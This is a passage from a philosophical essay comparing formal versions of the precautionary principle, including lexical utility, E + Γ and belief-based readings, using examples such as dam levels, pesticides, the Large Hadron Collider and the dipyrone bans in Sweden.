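The proposal is precise, but the regulator may have little basis for her numbers. Dominitz and Manski admit that a decision-maker may find it hard to assign a degree of membership to the residual state. Setting limits on its outcomes seems at least as hard. It may also be unclear which option is the safe one. Solar geoengineering could have unforeseen effects, but so could the warming it is meant to reduce, which might exceed the forecasts of every climate model. If the new option could be anywhere from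 500 worse to 300 better in the residual state, that state would contribute anything from 100 against it to 60 in its favour. With a known advantage of 10, the weighted sum could still favour either option.

Ordinary benefits still matter under this rule. In the refrigerant case, a known advantage of more than 100 would justify the new chemical no matter what surprise occurred within the assumed limits. The rule therefore doesn't imply the difference version, and Peterson's second theorem doesn't count against it. An advocate can have an exact rule for surprises if she accepts that large enough benefits may justify risking them.

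### When a special case refutes the whole principle

Both of Stefánsson's replies argue from a special case. He grants that the difference version covers only some situations, but says that if the precautionary principle implies a falsehood in those situations, the principle itself is false. The inference is valid, but it shows only that the general principle conflicts with the theorem's other conditions.

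An advocate can block the inference by denying that her principle implies the difference version. She might say her principle never applied to cases like the dam, where an engineer can name the one possible catastrophe and judge which water level makes it more likely. Stefánsson calls this kind of objection "perfectly valid" and doesn't try to answer it. Steel can't make this objection, having accepted the difference version and applied precaution even in some cases with known probabilities.

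She also needs a reason for narrowing the principle other than escaping the theorem. Limiting precaution to acts with several possible catastrophes would be arbitrary. If scientists established that a vaccine could cause fatal heart failure but not kidney failure, the danger of heart failure would be just as serious, and it would be strange if precaution no longer applied. Boyer-Kassem's examples with several catastrophes show that the difference version is incomplete, but they don't give a good reason to exclude cases with only one.

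Limiting precaution to unforeseen outcomes is less arbitrary, because Stirling and Gee's cases involve a problem the dam agency doesn't face. But it would exclude much of what people use the principle for. The Wingspread statement covers threats people already suspect, such as antibiotics in animal feed or a pesticide that may be toxic.

Under the narrower principle, research could also, oddly, weaken the case for protection. Suppose a regulator bans a farm chemical because nobody can say what it might do. Scientists then find that its only serious danger is that it could poison the region's drinking water, which it is considerably more likely to do than the chemical farmers already use. The principle no longer applies, so the regulator needs some other rule to decide whether better harvests justify the extra risk. She might reasonably use expected utility and find that they do. But if she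 thinks no improvement in the harvest could justify it, she has returned to the difference version, and the theorem applies after all.

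## Rules that rank precaution and expected value in order

Stewart suggests that precaution and trade-offs may conflict because in the theorems a chooser must apply both at once. A regulator could instead apply one first and use the other only to choose among the acts that remain. Paul Bartha, C. Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel would have her avoid catastrophe first and use expected utility to break ties. Stewart considers the opposite order, in which she rules out acts that fail a test of expected utility, then uses Γ-maximin to choose among the rest.

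### Lexical utilities

The rule that puts catastrophe first satisfies the conditions of Peterson's first theorem if the indifference clause is dropped. Bartha and DesRoches proposed it in 2021 as a model of the precautionary principle, and Steel and Bartha generalised it slightly in 2023, with the coronavirus pandemic as an example. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson 2024) defines the rule and then criticises it.

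Each outcome has two utilities. The first, $u_1$, is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The second, $u_2$, is an ordinary utility that covers the other costs and benefits. The regulator works out a separate expected utility from each:

$$EU_j(X)=\sum_s P(s\mid X)\,u_j(X\ \text{and}\ s),\qquad j=1,2$$

She should choose Y over X if and only if

$$EU_1(Y)>EU_1(X),\quad\text{or}\quad EU_1(Y)=EU_1(X)\ \text{and}\ EU_2(Y)>EU_2(X).$$

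"Lexical" refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Since $u_1$ is always −1 or 0, $EU_1$ is minus the probability of catastrophe. The regulator therefore picks the act with the lowest probability of catastrophe, and ordinary benefits matter only when acts tie on that probability.

This rule satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity, which implies that an ice cream is worth some tiny chance of death. Because it violates continuity, it also violates all the Archimedean conditions of Peterson, Stefánsson and Stewart, so the theorems that use them don't apply to it. If no possible outcome is catastrophic, $u_1$ is always 0 and the rule is ordinary expected utility. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023), in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, present this as a way to reconcile precaution with decision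 theory, since the regulator always maximises expected utility and precaution comes only from how she represents catastrophes.

The rule also handles the two farm chemicals better than a fixed limit does. Each replacement has a 0.7% risk, compared with 0.4% for the old chemical, so the regulator refuses both the wheat and potato replacements when she considers them separately. She also refuses them together, because 1.4% is more than 0.8%. As long as the parts of a plan don't interact, raising the risk of one part raises the risk of the whole, so her separate decisions can't conflict with her overall decision. Her decisions satisfy sub-alternative dominance, and she doesn't need to know what other manufacturers will propose.

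She also needs less information than expected utility requires. If she can't tell whether a pesticide has a 0.5% or a 2% chance of being toxic, she bans it either way, because not using it carries no such risk. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne report that Bartha and DesRoches give examples in which knowing that a probability isn't zero is enough.

### A difference of one in a million

The lexical rule can give up a large expected gain to avoid a tiny chance of catastrophe. Suppose only the outcome worth −1,000 counts as catastrophic, and the regulator choosing between Release, Restrict and Abandon learns that the hazard has a probability of one in a million. Release has an expected utility of 99.9989 and Restrict about 40. The rule still picks Restrict, because Restrict has no chance of catastrophe, and it would do so even if a safe release were worth a million instead of 100.

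Stefánsson's example is the Large Hadron Collider. Before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, first ran it in 2008, the biochemist Otto Rössler and others warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. Courts dismissed their lawsuits, and CERN's own review found no danger. Stefánsson thinks that CERN was right to go ahead, but that nobody could justifiably be 100% certain Rössler was wrong. If Rössler's arguments should have raised the probability of disaster at all, the lexical rule required CERN to abandon the experiment, however much physicists stood to learn from it.

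Steel and Bartha reply, as Stefánsson quotes them, that models simplify reality and "often assume that some unlikely yet possible events will not occur". A modeller could give the black hole a probability of zero, as an ordinary cost-benefit analyst probably would. That seems a fair description of practice, but it lets the modeller decide which events to ignore, and under this rule that decision alone can determine which option is chosen.

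The regulator could make the decision explicit by adding a *de minimis* limit to the rule, say one in 100,000. She could apply it to the chance of catastrophe or to the difference between two chances, or she could sort chances into bands, as the dam agency did. The table shows whether a difference of one in a million still overrides every ordinary benefit under each option.

| Version of the lexical rule | No risk against one in a million | 5% against 5.0001% |
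|---|---|---|
| No limit | yes | yes |
| Ignore chances below one in 100,000 | no | yes |
| Ignore differences below one in 100,000 | no | no |
| Treat chances in the same one-point band as equal | no | no |

Ignoring small probabilities reduces the rule's sensitivity to small changes only near zero. It also creates a new problem at the threshold, where a slight change in probability can reverse the decision. In Stefánsson's version of the collider case, a second dissenting professor comes forward, which raises the probability from just below the threshold to just above it, and CERN must cancel the experiment.

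A rule that ignores small differences in risk isn't transitive, because several differences below the limit can add up to one above it, as the small increases in risk did at the dam. Sorting risks into bands keeps the rule transitive, but a tiny difference between two risks on either side of a band's edge still overrides any benefit. A regulator who wants a transitive rule can make such cases rare, but she can't eliminate them while she keeps lexical priority.

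Bartha and DesRoches acknowledge that their model has absolutist implications but think these can be justified. In the passage Stefánsson quotes, their defence is largely pragmatic. They argue that the probabilities and utilities are sometimes too indeterminate for standard theory to give an answer. At other times, people's preferences are discontinuous over the realistic range of benefits and risks, even if some fantastic benefit would change their minds. Steel and Bartha similarly call the model a "sufficiently good approximation" that is likely to work better in practice than one that requires precise probabilities.

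How well the rule approximates expected utility depends on the size of the risk. At a hazard probability of 5%, expected utility also favours Restrict over Release if the catastrophe is worse than −1,240, which isn't far from the −1,000 in the example. At one in a million, the catastrophe would have to be worse than about −60 million. The pragmatic defence is therefore good when one act is considerably more dangerous than another and the catastrophe is very bad. It is poor when the acts differ only slightly in danger, unless the catastrophe is enormously worse than anything else at stake. The regulator needs at least a rough idea of the probabilities to know which situation she is in, which makes the rule somewhat less convenient.

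### Where a catastrophe begins

Even when outcomes are certain, the rule depends on an exact line between catastrophic and ordinary harm. Stefánsson imagines a government deciding whether to lock down the economy early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose it counts 10,000 patients in intensive care as catastrophic. All its health advisers agree that without a lockdown there would be at most 9,999, and the economists say a lockdown would be very expensive. The government is about to keep the economy open when another adviser, whom everybody distrusts, arrives and says the number will be 10,000. If there is any chance that he is right, no economic gain can justify staying open under the rule.

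One more patient can't matter that much from society's point of view. A threshold at 9,999 might be explained by the number of beds, since one more patient would force doctors to ration care. Stefánsson considers this the best explanation available but finds it insufficient, because only one patient would go without a bed, and the average chance of being that patient would be one in 10,000.

The government could say that the line is vague, and that one extra patient never turns an ordinary outcome into a catastrophe. Suppose the first in a series of policies leads to 5,000 patients, which is clearly not catastrophic, and each later policy adds one patient and enough money to make up for it. The government prefers each policy to the one before, up to the last, which leads to 10,000 patients and is clearly catastrophic. But it must also prefer the first policy to the last, so its preferences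 form a cycle.

The lexical rule might instead leave it indeterminate which of some neighbouring policies to choose. Stefánsson thinks this does not solve the problem. If the government may choose either policy, it may still go round the cycle. If neither choice is permitted, the government is paralysed whenever those are the only two options. He concludes that the lexical rule faces a trilemma: it attaches extreme importance to a trivial difference, permits cycles, or leads to paralysis.

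A defender could soften this by borrowing the choice functions that Stewart uses for incommensurable values. Suppose any cut-off from 7,000 to 8,000 patients is defensible. Each cut-off, combined with the lexical rule, picks the policy with one patient fewer than the cut-off. If the government accepts any policy that ranks first under at least one cut-off, it may choose any policy with 6,999 to 7,999 patients. It always has an acceptable option, and when it chooses from the whole series, it never accepts a clearly catastrophic one.

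This works only if the government looks at the whole series. A government that considers one additional patient at a time can still move from 5,000 to 10,000, then find that every defensible cut-off requires it to go back. So Stefánsson is right that vagueness permits cycles, although they seem less worrying if the government can compare all its policies at once.

The rule suits harms that don't come in degrees. Stefánsson suggests human extinction, a climatic tipping point and ecosystem collapse as examples, where a near miss may differ in kind from the disaster. These cases avoid the problem of the extra patient but not the problem of the tiny probability.

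### Catastrophes on both sides

When every option could lead to the same catastrophe, the lexical rule picks the one with the lowest chance of it. This lets Bartha and DesRoches answer Sunstein's objection that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis. But nearly everything a government does might slightly affect the chance of human extinction. If two policies almost never have exactly the same chance of causing it, the rule will almost never use expected utility to choose between them, because it does so only to break ties.

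Stefánsson points out that if extinction is the catastrophe, the model implies the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule may be sensible as a rough guide for people choosing which dangers to work on, but if it were applied exactly to a transport budget, a guess about the ninth decimal place of the extinction risk would outweigh every other consideration.

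Steel and Bartha also consider catastrophes that can happen together. If these are equally bad, the regulator should minimise their expected number. She should minimise the probability of a "terminal" catastrophe, after which nothing else makes a difference. Counting catastrophes helps with the earlier choice between a pesticide with a 10% chance of causing 1,000 deaths a year and one with a 9% chance of causing 10,000. The simpler rule required her to license the second. If each death counts as a catastrophe, she should license the first, because its expected number of deaths is lower.

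When discussing which Covid-19 patients should get treatment, Steel and Bartha suggest that each patient's death might count as a catastrophe. That is plausible for a small intensive care unit, but for a whole society it would mean that no ordinary benefit could justify even a slightly higher expected number of deaths, and society would have to keep lowering the speed limit as long as doing so saved anyone. Stefánsson rejects the view for public policy but finds it more plausible than treating some large number of deaths as catastrophic and one death fewer as ordinary.

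Sometimes the catastrophes on the two sides are of different kinds. Bartha and DesRoches mention that the model could have more than one harm threshold, and Steel and Bartha that it could have three or more utilities, but both papers leave such cases aside. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne examine one, in which a health authority must decide whether men who have sex with men may donate blood. Tests can't detect HIV for about ten days after someone contracts it, so a donor might unknowingly infect a patient. But refusing a whole group because of sexual orientation is discrimination, which some people also regard as a moral catastrophe.

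Let $p$ be the probability of an infection if the authority accepts these donors. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne describe three people who agree about the facts:

- Anna gives priority to preventing infection. She excludes the donors if $p$ is above zero, however small it is.
- Bob gives priority to avoiding discrimination, so he accepts them whatever $p$ is.
- Carmen puts both harms on one scale, on which an infection counts as −1 and discrimination as $-\alpha$. She excludes the donors only if $p$ is greater than $\alpha$.

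Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne take the ranking of harms as given, so they don't say who is right. This limits what their model can settle, because the disagreement is almost entirely about that ranking. Carmen avoids one kind of absolutism by weighing one catastrophe against the other, so a tiny probability of infection doesn't automatically decide her choice. But a tiny difference in her combined total of catastrophes would still override every ordinary benefit.

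### Expected utility first

Stewart's rule starts from a set of probability assignments, Γ. It combines Γ-maximin, which compares acts by their lowest expected utility, with a test that the philosopher Isaac Levi developed under the name E-admissibility. An act on a menu S passes this test if it maximises expected utility on at least one assignment in the set:

$$E(S)=\{X\in S:\ \text{for some } P\in\Gamma,\ EU_P(X)\geq EU_P(Y)\ \text{for all } Y\in S\}$$

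Each assignment ranks the acts, and an act is E-admissible if it comes first in at least one ranking. When values have no common scale, the set of assignments can include several utility functions as well as several probabilities. The test therefore covers both situations where defenders of precaution say ordinary expected utility fails.

Critics find the test too permissive, because under deep uncertainty almost every act may pass. Levi and others therefore added a second step. Stewart calls one version E + Γ. It first eliminates every act that isn't E-admissible, then applies Γ-maximin to the rest. If the set contains a single probability assignment, E + Γ is the same as maximizing expected utility.

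The order of the steps matters. Suppose an event has a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. One bet pays 10 if the event happens, another pays 10 if it doesn't, and each pays nothing otherwise. A third option pays 4 for certain.

| Option | Value at 0.3 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.7 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the event | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Bet against the event | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
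| Sure 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Γ-maximin alone picks the sure 4. But at every probability in the range, one of the bets is worth at least 5, so the sure 4 is never the best option. E + Γ therefore eliminates it, and the two bets tie with a minimum expected value of 3, so the chooser may take either. If she applied Γ-maximin first, only the sure 4 would remain, and the expected-utility test would eliminate nothing.

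A chooser who can toss a fair coin to decide between the bets has a better option than the sure 4, because the toss has an expected value of 5 whatever the probability of the event. Both rules then pick the toss. Γ-maximin picks it because its lowest expected value is 5, and E + Γ because it also ties for best when the event has a probability of 0.5. The rules disagree only if she can't toss a coin between the bets. The sure 4 then looks easier to defend, since she might say that, not knowing which bet is better, she is protecting herself from choosing the worse one.

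### Menus of three and menus of two

E + Γ always agrees with Γ-maximin on a menu of two acts, so the first test can change the outcome only when there are at least three. Suppose the menu is X and Y, and X's lowest value is higher than Y's. X must do better than Y on the assignment where Y does worst, so X passes the first test and wins the second.

This makes E + Γ sensitive to options that nobody takes. In the example, the bet on the event is acceptable when all three options are available. Without the bet against it, the choice is between a bet worth 3 to 7 and a sure 4. The sure 4 is now best at any probability below 0.4, so it passes the first test and wins. This violates the condition that an acceptable act should stay acceptable when other options are removed, which Stewart describes as perhaps the most central one in the theory of choice. E-admissibility and Γ-maximin each satisfy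 the condition when used alone.

E + Γ therefore also fails path independence. A committee following this rule that first compares the bet on the event with the sure 4, then compares the option it chose with the other bet, ends up with the sure 4.

A worse problem for an advocate of precaution is that E + Γ can eliminate a safe act. Suppose a government faces a blight in the country's main crop. The blight has one of two causes, each with its own remedy. The right remedy is worth 1,100, the wrong one leads to famine, worth −1,000, and using neither is worth a sure 40. The probability of the first cause is between 0.3 and 0.7. At every probability in that range, at least one remedy has an expected utility of 50 or more, which is better than using neither. E + Γ therefore requires the government to use one of the remedies, although either could have an expected utility as low as −370 and a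 70% chance of causing famine.

Γ-maximin and the lexical rule would both select leaving the crop alone, which is surely what most people would call precaution. A defence of E + Γ is that such cases arise only when the possible gain is larger than the catastrophe. With these figures, the right remedy must be worth more than 1,080. If it were worth 500, using neither remedy would be best at a probability of 0.5, so that option would pass the first test and win the second. E + Γ protects against catastrophe when the safe act is a reasonable choice on some probability assignment, but an advocate of precaution may want protection in other cases too.

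### Does E + Γ satisfy the difference version?

Stewart says that Γ-maximin satisfies the difference version when the higher chance of catastrophe gives the riskier act the lower minimum expected utility. It doesn't in the dam example, where the agency knows the probabilities and E + Γ is therefore the same as expected utility. With a dam failure valued at −1,000, Low has an expected utility of −20 and Full 10. E + Γ picks Full, even though its chance of failure is three percentage points higher.

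He suggests two ways to bring them closer. The agency could define "sufficiently more likely" so that a difference counts only if the riskier act also has a lower minimum expected utility. The difference version would then never forbid Full, because Full has the higher minimum. This definition fits the wording, but it makes whether a difference in risk is sufficient depend on how much water the agency would gain. The difference version was meant to exclude that consideration, so its advocates are unlikely to accept the definition.

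The agency could instead replace Γ-maximin with the difference version in the second step. It would then prefer the safer of two E-admissible acts if the difference in risk was large enough. This keeps the original meaning, but doesn't affect the choice at the dam, where only Full is E-admissible.

Stewart thinks E + Γ may appeal to "broad-minded" supporters of expected utility, while strong supporters of precaution will prefer the lexical model of Bartha and his coauthors. He notes that some people will object to strictly ranking either safety or expected utility above the other. They may think that a huge gain in safety is worth a small sacrifice of expected utility, and that a huge gain in expected utility is worth a small sacrifice of safety. He knows of no precise and coherent statement of that view.

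One candidate rule averages an act's lowest expected utility with its expected utility on the regulator's best single probability estimate. If her best estimate for the event is 0.5, each bet scores (3 + 5) / 2 = 4 and ties with the sure 4. The rule is precise, gives a complete ranking, and puts neither consideration strictly first. However, it is equivalent to Γ-maximin with a narrower range of probabilities, here from 0.4 to 0.6, so critics of Γ-maximin will object to it for the same reasons.

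### Both rules applied to the new technology

Under the lexical rule, the choice among Release, Restrict and Abandon depends mostly on which outcomes count as catastrophic, whereas under E + Γ it depends on what the regulator knows about the hazard.

| Probability of the hazard | Lexical rule, only −1,000 catastrophic | Lexical rule, −100 also catastrophic | E + Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Restrict | Abandon | Release |
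| Exactly 5% | Restrict | Abandon | Release |
| Between 1% and 10% | Restrict | Abandon | Restrict |
| Exactly 30% | Abandon | Abandon | Abandon |

The lexical rule excludes Release if the hazard has any chance of occurring. If −100 isn't catastrophic, expected utility then decides between Restrict and Abandon, and favours Restrict up to a hazard probability of about 28.6%. If −100 is catastrophic, Restrict has the same chance of catastrophe as Release, so the rule selects Abandon. Evidence that the hazard is unlikely doesn't change that choice unless it shows that the hazard is impossible.

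E + Γ picks Release when the regulator knows that the probability is 5%. When the regulator knows only that it lies between 1% and 10%, Release is best at the low end and Restrict is best at the high end, so both pass the first test. Abandon is never best, so it fails. Γ-maximin then picks Restrict over Release, as it did before.

Γ-maximin alone would give the same answers in every row. Release and Restrict both do worst when the hazard is at its highest probability, and Abandon is unaffected, so the act with the highest minimum is also the best act at that probability. The crop remedies are different because each does worst where the other does best. A regulator facing a single hazard may therefore never notice whether she is following Γ-maximin or E + Γ.

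### What each rule gives up

Several cautious rules also have a problem with bets that cancel each other out, such as one that pays 10 if an event happens and one that pays 10 if it doesn't. Someone who follows Γ-maximin and is offered each bet separately, with a sure 4 as the alternative, takes the 4 both times and gets 8. The two bets together would have paid a certain 10, which the rule ranks above 8. Γ-maximin therefore violates sub-alternative dominance, and so does E + Γ, because each of these choices is between two options. Risk weights lead to the same problem even when the event has a known probability of 0.5. With squared weights each bet is worth 2.5, so the chooser takes a sure 3 each time and ends up with 6 instead of 10.

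The fair coin example shows that Γ-maximin also violates the sure-thing principle. If the chooser will bet on the event after heads, she prefers to bet against it after tails, because that raises her minimum from 3 to 5. If she will bet against the event after heads, her preference for tails reverses. Her preference between the tails bets therefore depends on the heads bet, which the sure-thing principle forbids because the heads bet is the same whichever tails bet she chooses.

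The difference and threshold versions compare only some acts, so which conditions they violate depends on which other judgements the chooser accepts. In the table, "both versions" means these two, and Weak Archimedes for the difference version sets a minimum size for each increase in risk.

| Rule | What it gives up | Where this appears |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | both versions | it ranks Full above Low at the dam |
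| Maximin | covariance and both versions | it ranks pesticides equally if their worst outcomes are the same |
| Γ-maximin | the sure-thing principle, sub-alternative dominance and both versions | it takes a sure 4 twice, but prefers the two bets together |
| Risk weights | the sure-thing principle, sub-alternative dominance and both versions | the regulator plans to release, then restricts |
| Difference version | Stewart's Archimedean condition, and either Weak Archimedes or both transitivity and sub-alternative dominance | small increases in the water level add up to one it forbids |
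| Threshold version | Weak Archimedes at the limit, and either Weak Archimedes 2 or sub-alternative dominance | two acceptable chemicals together exceed the limit |
| Lexical priority | continuity and every Archimedean condition | a one-in-a-million hazard rules out Release |
| E + Γ | everything that Γ-maximin gives up, and the condition that acceptable acts stay acceptable on smaller menus | a bet is acceptable only while the opposite bet is available |

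## Precaution as a standard for belief or procedure

The rules compared so far all rank or select acts, and each gives up some condition that many people find plausible. Peterson advises against using precaution to rank or select acts. In *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?* (2007), he argues that people can overcome the principle's problems as a choice rule by paying more attention to what it implies they should believe. Other writers treat precaution as a standard for how officials set up a decision or which rule they use to make it.

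The theorems don't apply directly to such standards, but officials still have to act, so the conflict may come back when they do.

### The London drug trial

Peterson thinks a precautionary choice rule would prohibit most clinical trials, because nobody can foresee every reaction to a new drug without testing it on people. He describes a trial in London in March 2006, in which six healthy volunteers received an experimental antibody, TGN1412, at almost the same time and became critically ill. He thinks such trials must continue, but that it would have been reasonable for the researchers to expect an inflammatory overreaction. If they had expected one, they would not have given the drug to everyone at once. He argues that changing people's beliefs changes their decisions "without violating any principle of rationality".

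Elkin (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, lists three epistemic principles behind Peterson's proposal:

- Preference for false positives: when assessing a risk, it is better to believe wrongly that something is dangerous than to believe wrongly that it is safe.
- The ecumenical principle: a precautionary appraisal should consider every expert's view, not only those of the most prominent or influential.
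- Non-monotonicity: more (presumably more information) is not always better.

Peterson accepts that scientists usually have good reason to prefer missing a real effect to accepting a false one, since one false belief can lead to others. A risk assessor aims instead to protect people. Peterson says that a false alarm about a new substance is seldom disastrous, whereas false reassurance may be. But some false alarms could be disastrous. The World Health Organization feared that tens of thousands of Zambians might starve without food that their government considered unsafe.

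He rejects the further idea of reversing the burden of proof. Many people already believe that genetically modified food is safe, and he asks why they should change their minds without a reason. This is hard to reconcile with his advice to believe that a new drug is dangerous until sound science shows it is safe. He could reply that people have no earlier beliefs about a new drug, but then how cautious they should be would depend on what they happened to believe already.

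### Sweden's two bans on dipyrone

Peterson's drug-safety case concerns dipyrone, a painkiller also known as metamizole, which can cause agranulocytosis, a sometimes fatal loss of white blood cells. Sweden withdrew it in the 1970s. In 1986 an international study concluded that the risk was far lower than people had believed, and in 1995 Swedish regulators allowed it again for a limited number of patients. In 1999, after 14 new reports of adverse reactions, they banned it again.

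Peterson's principles support the second ban. Under them, regulators should consider new reports of harm as well as a prominent study, and should risk a false positive to avoid a false negative. But ordinary reasoning from evidence may justify the ban on its own. *Utilization pattern of metamizole in northern Sweden and risk estimates of agranulocytosis* counts ten cases of agranulocytosis reported in Sweden from 1996 to 1999. According to the German drug bulletin Der Arzneimittelbrief, the international study had put the extra risk at 1.1 cases per million users per week. At that rate, ten cases would take about nine million weeks of treatment, or roughly a week for every person in Sweden. The bulletin adds that a later Swedish investigation found one case per 1,439 prescriptions. Even without a preference for false positives, the regulators could have concluded that the international estimate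 was too low for Sweden.

Believing that a hazard exists also does not settle what to do about it. Prescrire International's *Sagas* (2025) reports that the European Commission decided in late 2024 to keep medicines containing metamizole on the market, although several countries had withdrawn them because of this disorder.

### When experts disagree

Peterson turns the ecumenical principle into rules for full belief, which doesn't come in degrees. People must believe what every expert believes, may believe what at least some experts believe, and must not believe what no expert believes. Elkin finds these rules inconsistent with the principle. If the most influential experts think a drug is safe and others disagree, the rules permit a regulator to side with the influential ones and so disregard the rest. Peterson could answer that the regulator may consider every view before taking a side.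 But the rules would still permit her to believe the drug is safe, so any caution has to come from the preference for false positives.

Elkin says she should instead keep every expert's probabilities. If two equally reliable experts put the chance that a treatment works at 30% and 90%, an average of 60% hides their disagreement, so she should work with both figures. This seems closer to the ecumenical principle, but she still needs a choice rule, and Elkin suggests two. The first is to maximise the lowest expected value, which is Γ-maximin and has all its drawbacks. The second permits an act only if it has the highest expected value on every expert's figures. If experts put the hazard from the new technology at between 1% and 10%, Release is best at one end of the range and Restrict at the other, so the second rule permits nothing.

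### Weaker evidence for worse harms

The philosopher Stephen John, whom Peterson cites, proposed in 2007 that regulators keep weighing risks, costs and benefits, but accept weaker evidence that a policy is linked to a specially bad outcome. John's proposal is narrower than Peterson's preference for false positives, which applies to risk assessment in general.

Suppose a regulator believes that a new painkiller causes a rash only if this is more than 50% likely, but believes that it causes a fatal blood disorder if this is more than 5% likely. If her evidence shows a 10% chance of the side effect in question, she believes that the drug causes the disorder, but would not believe that it causes a rash. She then treats what she believes as true and picks the act with the better outcome. If a ban is worth 0 and approving a drug that causes the disorder is worth −100, she bans it.

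John's later work makes the standard depend on the costs of both kinds of mistake. Juzaszek (2025), in *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment*, quotes him as saying that policymakers should require more evidence when a false alarm would cost more, and less when a missed danger would. To make this exact, let approval be worth $B$ if the drug is harmless and $-D$ if it is toxic, and let $p$ be the probability that it is toxic. A mistaken ban loses $B$ and a mistaken approval loses $D$, so a ban has the lower expected loss when

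$$pD>(1-p)B,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p>\frac{B}{B+D}.$$

The regulator believes that the drug is toxic when $p$ is above this level. With $D$ at 100 and $p$ at 10%, the two standards compare as follows:

| Value if harmless | Fixed 5% standard | Standard that varies with both costs | Expected utility of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | believe and ban | needs 4.8%: believe and ban | −5.5 |
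| 20 | believe and ban | needs 16.7%: approve | 8 |
| 200 | believe and ban | needs 66.7%: approve | 170 |

The varying standard always agrees with expected utility here, because it is the same calculation. It lets a large enough benefit offset a risk of catastrophe, so it violates the difference version and leads to no contradiction. But then precaution is just another description of cost-benefit analysis. The varying standard is also an odd standard for belief. If a rival painkiller disappeared from the market, this one would become more valuable, and the regulator might stop believing it was toxic even though her evidence hadn't changed.

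### From beliefs back to choices

The fixed standard does differ from expected utility, because the decision stays the same however large the benefit would be if the drug were harmless. In the dam case, the agency believes that the dam would hold at Low and Medium, where the risk is at most 5%, and fail at High and Full. It therefore prefers any level within the limit to any level above it, however much water the higher level would supply. This is Stefánsson's threshold version, but here it follows from the agency's beliefs.

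His theorem about the two farm chemicals also applies to beliefs. Suppose that whenever the probability of a poisoning is above 1%, the regulator believes it will happen, and otherwise she believes it won't. She believes that the wheat replacement won't poison the water, and she believes the same of the potato replacement, because each has a 0.7% risk. Yet she also believes that one of them will, because their combined risk is 1.4%. Her beliefs now contradict each other, just as her separate choices conflicted with her overall choice. She could remove the contradiction by accepting whatever follows from her beliefs about each chemical. But with 100 such chemicals, she would then believe that no poisoning will occur that year, even though the chance of one is about 50%.

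Full belief also discards information that a cautious person would want. If one pesticide has a 60% chance of causing 1,000 deaths a year and an otherwise identical one has a 40% chance, she believes that both are deadly and ranks them equally. Covariance requires her to prefer the second.

The varying standard has a further problem when she can choose a compromise. If she believes there is a hazard, she should pick Abandon, and if she believes there is none, she should pick Release. Neither belief leads her to Restrict, even though Restrict has the highest expected utility when the hazard is 10% likely. The varying standard could lead her to Restrict only if she believed in the hazard when comparing Restrict with Release and disbelieved in it when comparing Restrict with Abandon.

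Peterson's London example has the same structure. Giving TGN1412 to one volunteer at a time makes sense if the drug may be dangerous but may also be safe. Researchers who fully believed it would make volunteers critically ill should have cancelled the trial, which Peterson wanted to avoid. His advice works better if "believe" means "take the possibility seriously". The researchers then need a rule for acting on possibilities, and the theorems apply to that rule.

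Peterson later questioned standards of evidence that depend on the stakes. Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, ask whose losses determine how bad a harm is. An environmental agency may see the extinction of a salmon species in Alaska as severe, while a construction company does not. If anyone's loss can lower the standard of evidence, the standard will be low in almost every case. If the regulator averages everyone's interests, they argue, the standard may hardly respond to the actual damage. Cost-benefit analysts also have to weigh salmon against construction, so the problem isn't unique to the belief reading. But on that reading, regulators have to make value judgements before they can decide what to believe.

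Carter and Peterson also point out that evidence of harm can be weak because the probability is low or because the estimate of it is unreliable. Someone might know that one activity has a 30% chance of wiping out the salmon, and have only weak grounds for thinking that another has an 80% chance. A standard of evidence must settle which of them to restrict. If it sets separate limits for probability and reliability, a tiny fall in reliability can outweigh a large fall in probability, much as a tiny increase in risk did at the agency's 5% limit.

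### Protective beliefs and likely beliefs

A belief that protects people may be false. If the regulator believes that the painkiller causes the disorder, her belief is 90% likely to be false given her evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Peterson's view that decision-makers should seek beliefs likely to protect health, and that it matters less whether these are likely to be true. It also reports John Harris and Søren Holm's objection that discounting evidence in only one direction distorts people's picture of the world and may eventually do more harm than good.

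The usual reply is that scientists look for truth while regulators try to prevent harm. But people use the same belief in many decisions. The regulator's belief about the painkiller can protect people when the agency licenses drugs. If a hospital shares that belief, though, its doctors may blame the drug for a patient's illness and miss the real cause.

Juzaszek offers a subtler defence, arguing that the stakes can affect how much evidence a belief needs without counting as evidence themselves. He borrows an example from the philosopher Keith DeRose, in which DeRose is driving home on a Friday and considers leaving a bank deposit until Saturday. If little depends on the deposit, DeRose says he knows the bank will be open. If a late deposit would be disastrous, he no longer claims to know this, though his evidence is the same.

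The example is persuasive, but DeRose doesn't conclude that the bank will be closed. High stakes may likewise give the regulator a reason to stop believing that the painkiller is safe, but that doesn't justify believing that it is toxic.

Someone who treats precaution as a standard for belief can avoid the objection by assuming danger for the purpose of one decision without believing in it. Toxicologists do this when they divide an exposure level that was acceptable in animals, usually by 100, to estimate an acceptable dose for humans. They needn't believe that humans are 100 times as sensitive as the animals. This seems the most defensible form of the epistemic reading, but the assumption produces a limit on exposure, so precaution is again guiding action.

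### How officials set up the decision

Procedural readings of the principle set no standard for belief. In *The precautionary principle*, Katie Steele (2006) finds the principle's value in aspects of good decision-making outside formal theory. She argues that officials should compare each act with its feasible alternatives and represent all its potential outcomes, including scientifically uncertain ones. In her account, the principle's guidance on how bad the outcomes are and who bears the burden of proof comes from the ideals of sustainable development.

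This advice concerns the table of acts, states and outcomes, which the theorems take as given, but it can still make a great difference. Suppose engineers at the dam consider strengthening it so that a full reservoir is no more likely to fail than a low one is now. The risk would then be 4%, the same as Low's, and the chance of ample water would still be 80%. If the work is cheap, neither precaution nor expected utility favours any of the original levels over this option. The agency no longer faces a hard trade-off, though it would if the work proved impossible. The theorems therefore don't refute Steele's advice, because it doesn't cover how to choose once the table is complete.

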